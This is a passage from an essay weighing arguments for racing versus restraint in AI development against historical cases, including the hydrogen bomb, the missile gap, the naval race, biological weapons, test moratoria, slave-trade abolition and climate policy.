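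Truman decided otherwise, and announced on 31 January 1950 that the United States would develop the bomb. When a lawyer questioned Oppenheimer during the later inquiry into his loyalty, he conceded that the majority had opposed the programme itself and not just a crash effort, according to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*. By then Oppenheimer, the best-known advocate of restraint, had come to accept premise 1. He supported the bomb once Teller's work in 1951 had shown how to build it, largely because he thought the Soviets would inevitably make one, according to Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb*.

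### What waiting would have cost

In 1975 York tried to work out what would have happened if Truman had taken the committee's advice. He assumed that the Soviets would have ignored American restraint and tested their intermediate bomb in August 1953, as they did. That bomb got part of its energy from fusion, but it was probably less powerful than the 500-kiloton fission bomb the Americans had tested the year before. The Soviet test would have alarmed Washington into starting a crash programme. The programme would have had faster computers than in 1950 and results from the boosting experiments. York thought it would have produced a true "superbomb" of several megatons between September 1955 and April 1956.

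| | First American superbomb | First Soviet superbomb |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| York's most probable alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |
| York's worst plausible alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 |

In the worst case, the Soviets would have been about five months ahead. York thought a few months wouldn't have mattered, because a country usually needs several years to turn a successful prototype into a large stock of weapons. In 1955, the United States also had roughly 3,000 nuclear warheads, and the Soviet Union had about 200.

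York considered a long Soviet delay more likely, because Soviet scientists had learned from the American superbomb test of November 1952 that a much better design existed, and its fallout may have given them clues about how it worked. An order from Lavrenti Beria, who ran the Soviet programme, gives this some support. Beria told his chief scientist that the Americans had apparently tested devices like the one the scientist's team was building, and demanded every effort to finish it. The order concerned the intermediate bomb of 1953, so American testing may have hurried even the Soviet test whose date York left unchanged.

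Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became the country's most famous dissident, thought American restraint would have achieved nothing. In a passage that EncycloSearch reproduces, he wrote that Soviet leaders would have seen it as either a clever feint or stupidity, and would have taken advantage of it in both cases. Sakharov was a young physicist in 1950 and didn't advise Stalin on policy, but Holloway, who worked from Soviet archives, came to a similar view. A notice of Holloway's book in Amok Dispatch quotes him on Stalin's "malevolent and suspicious personality" as a reason to doubt that Stalin would have shown restraint in return. York's chronology also supports this view, since both countries began high-priority programmes between late 1949 and early 1950.

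York and Sakharov can both be right, because Sakharov was judging whether Stalin would have stopped and York was judging what America would have lost if he hadn't. Premise 1 of the arms-race argument was probably true of the hydrogen bomb, but premise 2 was probably false for a delay of about three years, because the United States could detect Soviet tests, start late and still more or less keep up. York also saw a small chance of a much better result. A delay might have lasted until Eisenhower and Khrushchev were in power, and both were more interested in limiting arms than their predecessors.

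York had the advantage of hindsight, while Truman had to decide five months after a test that had surprised most of his government. York also assumed that American scientists would have found the key design about as quickly after 1953 as they did after 1950. Teller said nobody could have gone on with confidence without a large test in 1951, which the Americans had added to their plans in response to the first Soviet bomb. If the Americans had needed two or three more years to find the design, the Soviets would have had a real lead in very large bombs. York's answer was that the American stock of fission bombs would still have been enough to deter an attack.

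A country that slows down in AI would need a substitute of the same kind. The American nuclear arsenal would probably deter China from attempting conquest, if Fearon is right about deterrence, but it wouldn't stop Chinese hackers with better tools from stealing secrets. The case for waiting is therefore stronger for systems that would matter mainly in an all-out war than for those a rival could use every day.

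### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. American intelligence analysts soon estimated that the Soviets could have 500 such missiles by the early 1960s. Khrushchev encouraged these estimates by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. In the 1960 election campaign, John F. Kennedy accused the Republicans of letting a missile gap open.

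Eisenhower doubted that the gap existed, partly because American spy planes had photographed so few missile sites, but he did not want to reveal how much the planes could photograph. New reconnaissance satellites then covered far more of the Soviet Union. In September 1961 the intelligence agencies cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. The United States already had more missiles than that, and many more long-range bombers than the Soviet Union. The earlier figure of 500 was 20 to 50 times the new estimate, though analysts had lowered their forecasts several times in between.

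The analysts estimated how many missiles the Soviet Union could build and, because they knew little about its plans, assumed it would build close to that many. But the first Soviet missile was cumbersome and expensive to deploy, and Moscow chose to wait for better ones. An analyst of Chinese AI could make a similar mistake by estimating what Chinese laboratories could do if Beijing gave them every available chip, then assuming that Beijing intends to do so. Khrushchev's boasts, which were meant partly to hide weakness, misled Americans, and bold statements by Chinese executives could do the same.

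The American build-up continued after the estimate was corrected, and the Kennedy administration deployed about 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Khrushchev put shorter-range missiles in Cuba in 1962, partly because the Soviet Union had few missiles that could reach the United States from its own territory, and this brought the two countries close to nuclear war. The Soviet Union then rapidly expanded its long-range force, passing the United States in number of missiles around 1970. The false alarm in the United States may have helped cause this expansion, though the Soviet armed forces had their own reasons to want more missiles.

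### The Anglo-German naval race

Prasad and Welch use the naval race before the First World War to argue that a country must stay ahead of its rival at all times. Germany really was racing, and passed five laws to expand its fleet between 1898 and 1912. When a British official asked Kaiser Wilhelm II whether Germany could build fewer ships, the Kaiser said he would rather fight, because the matter was "a question of national honour and dignity".

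In 1906 Britain completed HMS Dreadnought, a faster battleship with far more heavy guns than any other. It made all older battleships look obsolete. Britain had many more of those than Germany did, so it lost much of its advantage and Germany could compete from a smaller deficit. The navy's defenders argued that other countries were about to build such ships anyway. They had good reason to think so, because Japan had already started work on a similar ship and the US Congress had approved two. Dreadnought is therefore one of the better historical examples of "someone else will do it", and going first gave Britain a head start of almost three years over Germany's first ship of the type.

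Battleships are hard to hide, but Britain and Germany still misjudged each other. In 1909 many people in Britain believed that Germany was secretly building faster than its laws allowed. H. H. Mulliner, the head of an armaments company that wanted government orders, was among those who raised the alarm. Conservatives demanded eight new ships at once. Churchill, then a minister, thought that four would do. He joked, in a line that Prasad and Welch repeat, that the Admiralty had asked for six ships, the economists had offered four, and the government compromised on eight. He later wrote that the secret German dreadnoughts had never existed.

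Attempts to agree on a limit failed. In talks in 1912, Germany would slow its shipbuilding only if Britain promised to stay neutral in a European war, and Britain refused. That year and the next, Churchill, who now ran the British navy, publicly proposed a "naval holiday", a year in which neither country would start a new battleship. Germany wasn't interested, because its shipyards needed the work and a freeze would have preserved the British lead. Beijing objects to Amodei's plan for a similar reason. The race eased without an agreement, because Germany decided it needed the money for its army.

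Britain entered the war in 1914 with a clear lead over Germany in dreadnoughts. Its fleet kept the German one in port for most of the war and cut Germany off from overseas trade, a large benefit that was probably worth the cost. But the lead had not prevented the war, and the rivalry had pushed Britain towards France and Russia, on whose side it then fought. Neither navy had prepared for the submarine, the weapon that came closest to defeating Britain at sea. ChinaTalk's editor observes in a note to Prasad and Welch's essay that navies had underinvested in submarines before the war. Governments that compare AI benchmarks could also be overlooking the capabilities that will matter most.

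The naval race supports Prasad and Welch less than they suggest. Germany was behind throughout, which was expensive and frustrating but not fatal. Britain did not attack it in peacetime, although at least one senior British admiral suggested doing so.

### AI beside the four cases

| | Was the rival racing? | Did the leader speed up the follower? | Did coming first bring lasting power? | Did the winner share the danger? | Could each side see the other? |
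|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Germany had stopped by 1942; the Soviets raced from August 1945 | Yes, by example and through spies | A four-year monopoly with limited influence | Only once the rival could retaliate | The Soviets saw a lot, the Americans little |
| Hydrogen bomb | Yes | Probably, by showing that it would work | No, the Soviets followed in three years | Yes, from retaliation and fallout | They could detect tests, but not designs |
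| Missile gap | Much more slowly than forecast | Probably, after 1961 | No, the Soviets caught up within about ten years | Yes, from nuclear war | Poorly until the satellites |
| Naval race | Yes, until about 1912 | Yes, by making older ships obsolete | Control of the sea's surface in wartime | Little from the ships themselves | Mostly, but with false alarms |
| AI | Several companies are; the Chinese state not clearly | Yes, mainly through copying | Unknown; the present lead is about seven months | Yes, if people lose control of it | Data centres are visible, capabilities much less so |

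In all four cases, the follower had time to respond, perhaps because the rivals were great powers of similar strength. By contrast, in the late nineteenth century, European armies with machine guns conquered much of Africa from people who could not obtain or make such weapons in time. The four cases suggest that a lead is unlikely to be decisive while the follower can still copy the leader or build a defence, but they don't show that a lead is never decisive.

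AI differs from these weapons in four ways that affect how much we can learn from the comparison. First, private companies build frontier AI, mainly for paying customers. Truman could have kept the United States out of the hydrogen bomb race with one decision, but no president could end the AI race so simply, because American companies are also racing each other. Arms companies had an interest in the naval race too, as Mulliner's example shows, but they built battleships only when a government ordered them.

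AI also has enormous civilian value, so giving up better AI would deprive people of medicines and jobs. Giving up the hydrogen bomb would not have done this, since the General Advisory Committee could say that the bomb had no known non-military uses. Of the differences from past arms races, this one counts most in favour of continuing, and it makes past restraint in weapons a poor guide to how easily countries could accept limits on AI. It also makes a rival's intentions harder to judge, because a data centre, unlike a battleship, has many uses.

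Copying matters even more. The Soviets needed four years and a vast industrial effort to make a bomb from a partly stolen design. Chinese AI laboratories, which can distil American models, are only months behind, so a lasting monopoly is less likely in AI than in nuclear weapons. Dangerous AI could also reach many more countries and groups, because anyone with enough computing power can run a copied model, while a bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which are scarce and hard to make.

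The most important difference is that the danger may come from the technology itself. According to Rendall and colleagues, earlier arms races also carried the risks of war and of a rival getting ahead, but the risk of losing control is new. Nuclear weapons also surprised their designers, but a bomb has no aims and cannot copy itself. The Americans expected their Bravo test of March 1954 to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15 and spread radioactive fallout over inhabited islands, but the explosion itself was over in moments.

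The closest precedent is the fear during the Manhattan Project that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists calculated before the first test that it would not. Nobody knows how to do a similar calculation for a superintelligence. In 1942 it mattered a great deal whether Hitler or Roosevelt got the bomb first, because whoever had the bomb could control its use. If nobody could control a superintelligence, it would matter much less who built it first.

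## Comparisons with past restraint

Countries have sometimes given up a weapon or a profitable trade before their rivals did. These cases bear on premise 1 more directly than arms races do, because one side stopped and historians can see what the other side did next. The useful questions in each case are what the country gave up, whether others followed, and why.

### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would never use biological weapons, would destroy its stocks, and would limit its research to defence. A six-month government review had concluded that the weapons offered no compelling military advantage to a country with a nuclear arsenal. The United States destroyed its stocks over the next three years and let the press watch.

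In *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969), Nixon also backed a British proposal for a treaty and said he hoped other nations would do the same. The Soviet Union opposed the proposal at first but dropped its opposition in 1971. The two superpowers then removed two important parts of the British draft, a ban on research and a provision for on-site inspections. Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it came into force in 1975.

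The Soviet Union signed the treaty but expanded its biological weapons programme instead of ending it. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), the Central Committee approved a massive expansion at the end of 1971. The programme eventually had 40 to 50 facilities, some of which could start producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. Soviet scientists used then-new genetic engineering methods to make germs that could resist antibiotics or evade vaccines. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after one of its directors defected in 1989.

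Soviet leaders had reasons to expand the programme besides the American withdrawal. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia*, gives a large role to Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist who advised the Politburo. Soviet biology was far behind Western biology, and Ovchinnikov wanted money to catch up. He reportedly said that nobody in the Central Committee would pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you’ll get full support." He could argue that the Pentagon was likely to use genetic engineering for weapons, and the Soviet armed forces already tended to copy American technology.

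The American decision to give up biological weapons may have helped opponents of the Soviet programme for a while. Some Soviet officers thought biological weapons were useless now that the country had so many nuclear ones, and they could point out that the Americans had reached the same conclusion. The programme's supporters probably answered that the Americans had lied and moved the work to universities and private companies. The security police told scientists in the secret laboratories the same thing. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence would have known this was false but would not necessarily have told the people making decisions.

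Four Soviet officials, led by the health minister, visited former American weapons laboratories in August 1972, and the minister complained that the visit was superficial. The Americans could show him an empty building, but that didn't prove there was no secret laboratory somewhere else. An American AI company that had stopped a training run would have the same difficulty proving that it wasn't secretly conducting another one elsewhere.

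American agencies also undermined their own government's message. The FBI and the army had been feeding false information about American weapons research to Soviet intelligence since 1965. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to tell Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme. The White House found out in early 1971, and the operation ended by the middle of the year.

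Historians are unsure how much harm this did. Leitenberg and Zilinskas suggested in their book that the false stories may have led to a huge expansion of Soviet work on anthrax, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Two years later Leitenberg wrote that, judging by his interviews with former Soviet officials and scientists, the deception had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. Both could be true, since a government that had already decided to cheat might still make more anthrax if it thought its rival was making more.

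Restraint therefore failed to bind the Soviet Union, but that does not show that it harmed the United States. Nixon (1969) had promised that limiting the American programme to research would not leave the country open to surprise. He was wrong, because the Soviet programme stayed largely hidden for almost two decades. But Soviet bombers carrying these weapons could not have reached any part of the continental United States except Alaska. Europe and China were the likely targets, so America's allies were at greater risk than Americans were.

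An American stock of germ weapons would have done little to protect Americans, because the United States already threatened nuclear retaliation and a few tons of anthrax would hardly have made that threat more frightening. Continuing the American programme might also have helped the Soviet one. Leitenberg notes that nearly every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed something already visible in the American programme before 1969. Another 20 years of American work would have given Soviet scientists more to copy. The people known to have died from the Soviet weapons were Soviet citizens, at least 66 of whom were killed in 1979 when anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk.

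Some writers doubt that the biological weapons the United States gave up were useless. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*, secret American field trials had shown that the weapons could kill on a massive scale. In its account, Nixon's renunciation misleadingly signaled to poorer countries that the weapons weren't worth having, in the hope of keeping a cheap substitute for the atomic bomb out of their hands. If so, part of the benefit came from discouraging countries other than the Soviet Union, and Soviet cheating did not cancel that part.

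### Nuclear tests and arsenals

The nuclear powers tried restraint several times during the Cold War, with very different results. In March 1958, just after finishing a series of nuclear tests, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing. The United States and Britain went ahead with their own planned tests, and the Soviet Union resumed testing that autumn. By early November all three had stopped, as talks on a permanent ban began in Geneva.

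None of the three tested a weapon for almost three years, although they had no treaty and no inspectors. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume, but promised to give notice first. France, which had not promised to stop testing, tested its first bomb in February 1960. On 30 August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, Khrushchev announced that Soviet tests would start again. The first took place two days later, and in October the Soviet Union set off the largest nuclear explosion in history, of about 50 megatons.

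Soviet scientists must have been preparing for months. The Americans managed an underground test within about two weeks but didn't begin a large series of atmospheric tests until April 1962. Kennedy said the United States would never again offer a moratorium without inspection. The lost time did little military harm, though, because the United States still had roughly ten times as many warheads as the Soviet Union. The moratorium had tended to preserve that advantage, which gave Soviet generals a good reason to want it to end.

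Kennedy tried again in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. In a speech at American University in Washington, he said that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full, and Moscow soon stopped jamming Voice of America broadcasts. By 5 August the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The episode is often cited as an example of Osgood's method of small announced steps.

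The partial ban succeeded because it avoided the dispute over inspections that had blocked a complete ban. Underground tests were hard to tell from earthquakes at a distance, so the United States had demanded at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and Khrushchev had offered no more than three. A test in the atmosphere scatters fallout that foreign aircraft can collect, so neither side had to let in inspectors. The treaty still allowed underground tests, and each side carried out more of them after 1963 than it had carried out tests of all kinds before. France and China refused to sign and went on testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but hardly slowed the arms race.

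Mikhail Gorbachev went further than Kennedy by stopping all Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of Hiroshima, and inviting the United States to do the same. He extended the halt several times and, in 1986, let scientists working with a private American group set up instruments near the main Soviet test site. The Reagan administration answered that it needed tests to develop new warheads and missile defences, and that the Soviet Union had just finished its own series. The United States carried out about two dozen tests before the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

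In this case the United States was the rival that premise 1 describes. It kept testing regardless of what the Soviet Union did, and better evidence of Soviet good faith would not have stopped it, because it wanted the tests for their own sake. Gorbachev's example still had some effect on American politics. The House of Representatives voted for a limited halt in 1986, and Congress imposed a moratorium on American tests in 1992, after Gorbachev had announced another moratorium and the Soviet Union had dissolved.

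The quickest response came in 1991. On 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would scrap its land-based short-range nuclear weapons, remove tactical ones from its ships, and take its bombers off alert. He asked Moscow to take similar steps but did not wait for an answer. Gorbachev announced matching cuts eight days later, and thousands of warheads left service on each side. An attempted coup in Moscow that August had made both governments afraid of losing track of Soviet warheads, and the end of the Warsaw Pact had left most of these weapons with little purpose. Neither side inspected the other's cuts, and American officials later doubted that Russia had completed all of its own.

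| Step | What the rival had to give up to match it | Could the rival check? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium of 1958 | New warhead designs | It could detect large tests, but not preparations | Matched for almost three years, then broken |
| Kennedy's offer, 1963 | Little, since it could test underground | Yes, from outside the country | A treaty within two months |
| Gorbachev's halt, 1985 | Tests for weapons the United States wanted | Better than before, with instruments near the site | No American halt while it lasted |
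| Bush's cuts, 1991 | Weapons that Soviet leaders also wanted to remove | Poorly | Matched in eight days |

These four steps suggest that whether a rival reciprocates depends more on what it has to give up than on how well it can check the other side's restraint. The United States ignored the Soviet step it had the best access to check, while the Soviet Union quickly matched the American cuts of 1991, which it could hardly verify. Visibility mattered more to whether restraint lasted. In 1961 the Soviet Union could prepare in secret to break the moratorium, but after 1963 neither side could have tested in the atmosphere without the other finding out.

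The two steps that rivals answered most readily also came soon after a scare, the missile crisis in one case and the coup in the other. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 alarmed Amodei, but no AI event has yet frightened both Washington and Beijing. China might be more likely to match an American step if that meant giving up something it also fears. The two countries could start with systems that can rewrite their own goals, which Gao Wen is willing to restrict.

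### The slave trade

Members of the British Parliament used a version of premise 1 to defend the Atlantic slave trade. They said that if Britain gave it up, the French, Dutch, Spanish and Portuguese would take over its share, leaving Africans no better off and Britain poorer.

By 1792 few speakers were willing to defend the slave trade itself. The prime minister, William Pitt, observed on 2 April that the House now disagreed only about when to end it. He answered the argument that Britain should wait for its rivals by asking how the evil could ever end if every nation waited for all the others to agree. Foreigners had a better excuse for waiting, he said, because no European country was more deeply involved in the trade than Britain or more likely to be followed if it stopped.

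The House voted by 230 to 85 for gradual abolition, a compromise that Wilberforce suspected was meant to postpone abolition forever. Parliament did not ban the trade completely until 1807. British ships then carried about half of the slaves crossing the Atlantic, and British colonies grew more than half of the world's sugar.

Pitt was too optimistic about Britain's example. The United States banned slave imports in 1808 but did almost nothing until 1862 to stop slavers from sailing under its flag. Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, find that American, French, Spanish and other traders took over the markets Britain had left. In the 35 years after abolition, sugar production in the British West Indies fell by almost a quarter, while production in competing slave economies more than tripled.

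Their figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the British slave trade rivals replaced.

1. In the 1790s, slave ships took 771,000 people to the main colonies in the Americas. British ships carried about 52% of the trade in those years, or some 400,000 people, which leaves 370,000 for everyone else.
2. Between 1811 and 1850, when Britain had almost left the trade, ships carried an average of 525,000 people per decade.
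3. Other countries therefore carried about 155,000 more per decade than before, which is 39% of what Britain had given up.

The true figure could be much higher or lower, because other things changed too. The revolution in Haiti and the American ban both reduced demand, and British patrols caught some of the ships that might have replaced British ones. But the opponents of abolition had predicted a figure close to 100%. If 39% is roughly right, British withdrawal prevented a great deal of harm even though rivals moved quickly to replace British traders.

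Kaufmann and Pape estimate that the campaign against the slave trade cost Britain about 1.8% of national income a year for 60 years, and that about 5,000 people died, mostly of disease. The items they list add up to 1.95%. About three-quarters of that was lost business for British merchants, shippers and exporters, while the navy and diplomats who enforced the policy cost only 0.05% of national income. The estimate depends heavily on what merchants would have earned if the trade had continued, so the precise figure should be treated with some caution. Still, rich countries today spend a far smaller share of national income on foreign aid. Britain remained the leading naval and industrial power throughout the campaign.

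Other countries eventually stopped trading slaves mainly because Britain made them. It paid some governments, pressed others into treaties, and from 1839 began to search Portuguese ships without permission. It fought a short war with Brazil in 1850, after which Brazil enforced its own ban, and Cuba followed in 1867. Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British efforts with ending about 80% of the trade. The French and Americans suspected that the British patrols were an excuse to control the seas, much as Chinese commentators suspect that Amodei's plan is an excuse to control AI.

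Britons kept paying largely for domestic reasons. The movement's core was Protestants outside the Church of England, who saw slavery as one of many sins for which God might punish their country. They were few, but they often held the balance between the main parties. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) describes research by Gwee and Tan on the votes in Parliament about ending the patrols. They found that support for the patrols came mainly from principled opposition to the slave trade.

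A campaign to slow AI would need less idealism than Britain's campaign against the slave trade, because it would protect the people making the sacrifice as well as foreigners. But it would lack some of Britain's advantages. A slave ship had to cross an ocean that the Royal Navy dominated, and no government's security depended on owning slaves. The United States has no comparable way to stop work in a Chinese data centre, although chip controls can slow it.

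### Climate policy

Opponents of cutting greenhouse gas emissions often say it is pointless while China keeps emitting. American senators made this argument long before China became the largest emitter. In July 1997 they voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that limited rich countries' emissions without also limiting those of developing countries. The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, which was agreed that December. China now produces about a third of the world's carbon dioxide, more than the United States and the European Union together.

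However China responds, the comparison between cutting carbon emissions and restraining AI is weak if one uncontrolled AI system is enough for the worst outcome, because any remaining project could then cause all of the damage. Each tonne of carbon dioxide adds to the warming, so a tonne that Germany doesn't emit prevents some damage even if China emits a billion. Some production moves abroad when one country raises the price of pollution, but economic models usually find that this cancels only 5–25% of the cut.

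A further reply is that early movers made clean technology cheaper for everyone. In 2000 Germany began to guarantee high prices for solar power for 20 years. German households paid for this through their electricity bills, at a cost that eventually came to billions of euros a year. Manufacturers built larger factories to meet the demand and learned to make panels more cheaply. As a rule of thumb, the price of solar panels has fallen by about 20% each time the total capacity ever built has doubled. After n doublings, the price is therefore

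0.8ⁿ × the original price.

World solar capacity grew from about 1 gigawatt in 2000 to 100 gigawatts in 2012, or 6.6 doublings, enough to cut the price by about 77%. About a third of the 2012 capacity was in Germany. If nobody had bought those panels and nothing else had changed, the price under the rule would have been only about 14% higher. Germany probably had a larger effect by giving a young industry customers when few others would buy, but that is harder to measure.

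China then built huge numbers of panels because they were cheap and its government wanted the industry. In 2023 it installed more than half of the world's new solar capacity. Chinese companies now make over 80% of the world's panels, and several leading German manufacturers went bankrupt. The policy helped the climate, but a country that cared mostly about staying ahead would have regretted it, because the follower took over the leader's industry.

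Restraint in AI has no similar effect on prices. When an American company delays a model, it does not become cheaper for a Chinese company to delay its own. It may become more expensive, because the Chinese company would give up possible sales to customers who would have bought the American model. Germany also helped other countries by building something they wanted to copy, whereas the purpose of a slowdown is to build less.

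AI restraint could also be useful because of drafting. An American slowdown would withhold some of the help that Chinese laboratories get from American models, without having to persuade China of anything. A closer comparison from energy would be a country that led the world in drilling technology and stopped improving its drills. Its rivals would keep pumping oil but have fewer new methods to borrow.

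Safety research is the closest equivalent in AI to cheap solar panels. If American laboratories used a delay to develop and publish better ways of testing and controlling models, everyone could take precautions with less time and effort. Even a government with no interest in slowing down might adopt a method that took a week instead of three months. But such methods can also speed up the race. Training models on human ratings of their answers began partly as safety research and later helped turn language models into popular products.

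### The closest case

| | Military value | Could others see whether a country complied? | Who shared the danger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Disputed, though the US government called it low | Hardly, because weapons work resembled medical research | Potentially everyone, through accidents and epidemics |
| Nuclear tests | High | Easily in the atmosphere, less so underground | Everyone, through fallout |
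| Tactical warheads, 1991 | Low by then | Poorly | Both sides, through theft or accident |
| Slave trade | Little, apart from the wealth it brought | Ships were visible, but could change flags | Mainly the people enslaved |
| Greenhouse gases | Little | Mostly | Everyone |
| AI | High, and possibly very high | Data centres are visible, their work much less so | Everyone, if people lose control of it |

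Nuclear testing is the closest match to AI in military value, but biological weapons are closer in two other respects and are probably the best match overall. A laboratory can use the same equipment to make vaccines or weapons, just as a data centre can serve customers or train a dangerous model, and an escaped germ, like an escaped AI, could harm the country that made it. AI is somewhat easier to monitor, however. The Soviet Union hid dozens of biological weapons facilities from Western governments for years, and the largest data centres would be hard to hide.

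The biological weapons case is awkward for both sides of the AI debate. A rival signed a treaty and secretly violated it on an enormous scale, which is what supporters of racing fear. Yet the United States, which had stopped its own program, came to no apparent harm. It could risk being deceived because it had nuclear weapons to fall back on, but those would be less help against hacking or espionage.

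A supporter of racing could cite the Soviet germ factories, the broken moratorium of 1961 and Britain's lost sugar trade. An opponent could cite the treaty of 1963, the cuts of 1991 and the eventual end of the slave trade. Several episodes could support either side, depending on when the account ends. Britain's sacrifice seemed costly and mostly useless in 1840, but the Atlantic slave trade was over by 1870.

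The cases also share a bias that is harder to correct. Governments usually give up weapons they don't much want, so past renunciations make restraint look easier than it would be for a technology they prize. Nixon, for example, gave up biological weapons such as anthrax but kept nuclear missiles. Neither Washington nor Beijing thinks it could easily do without advanced AI.
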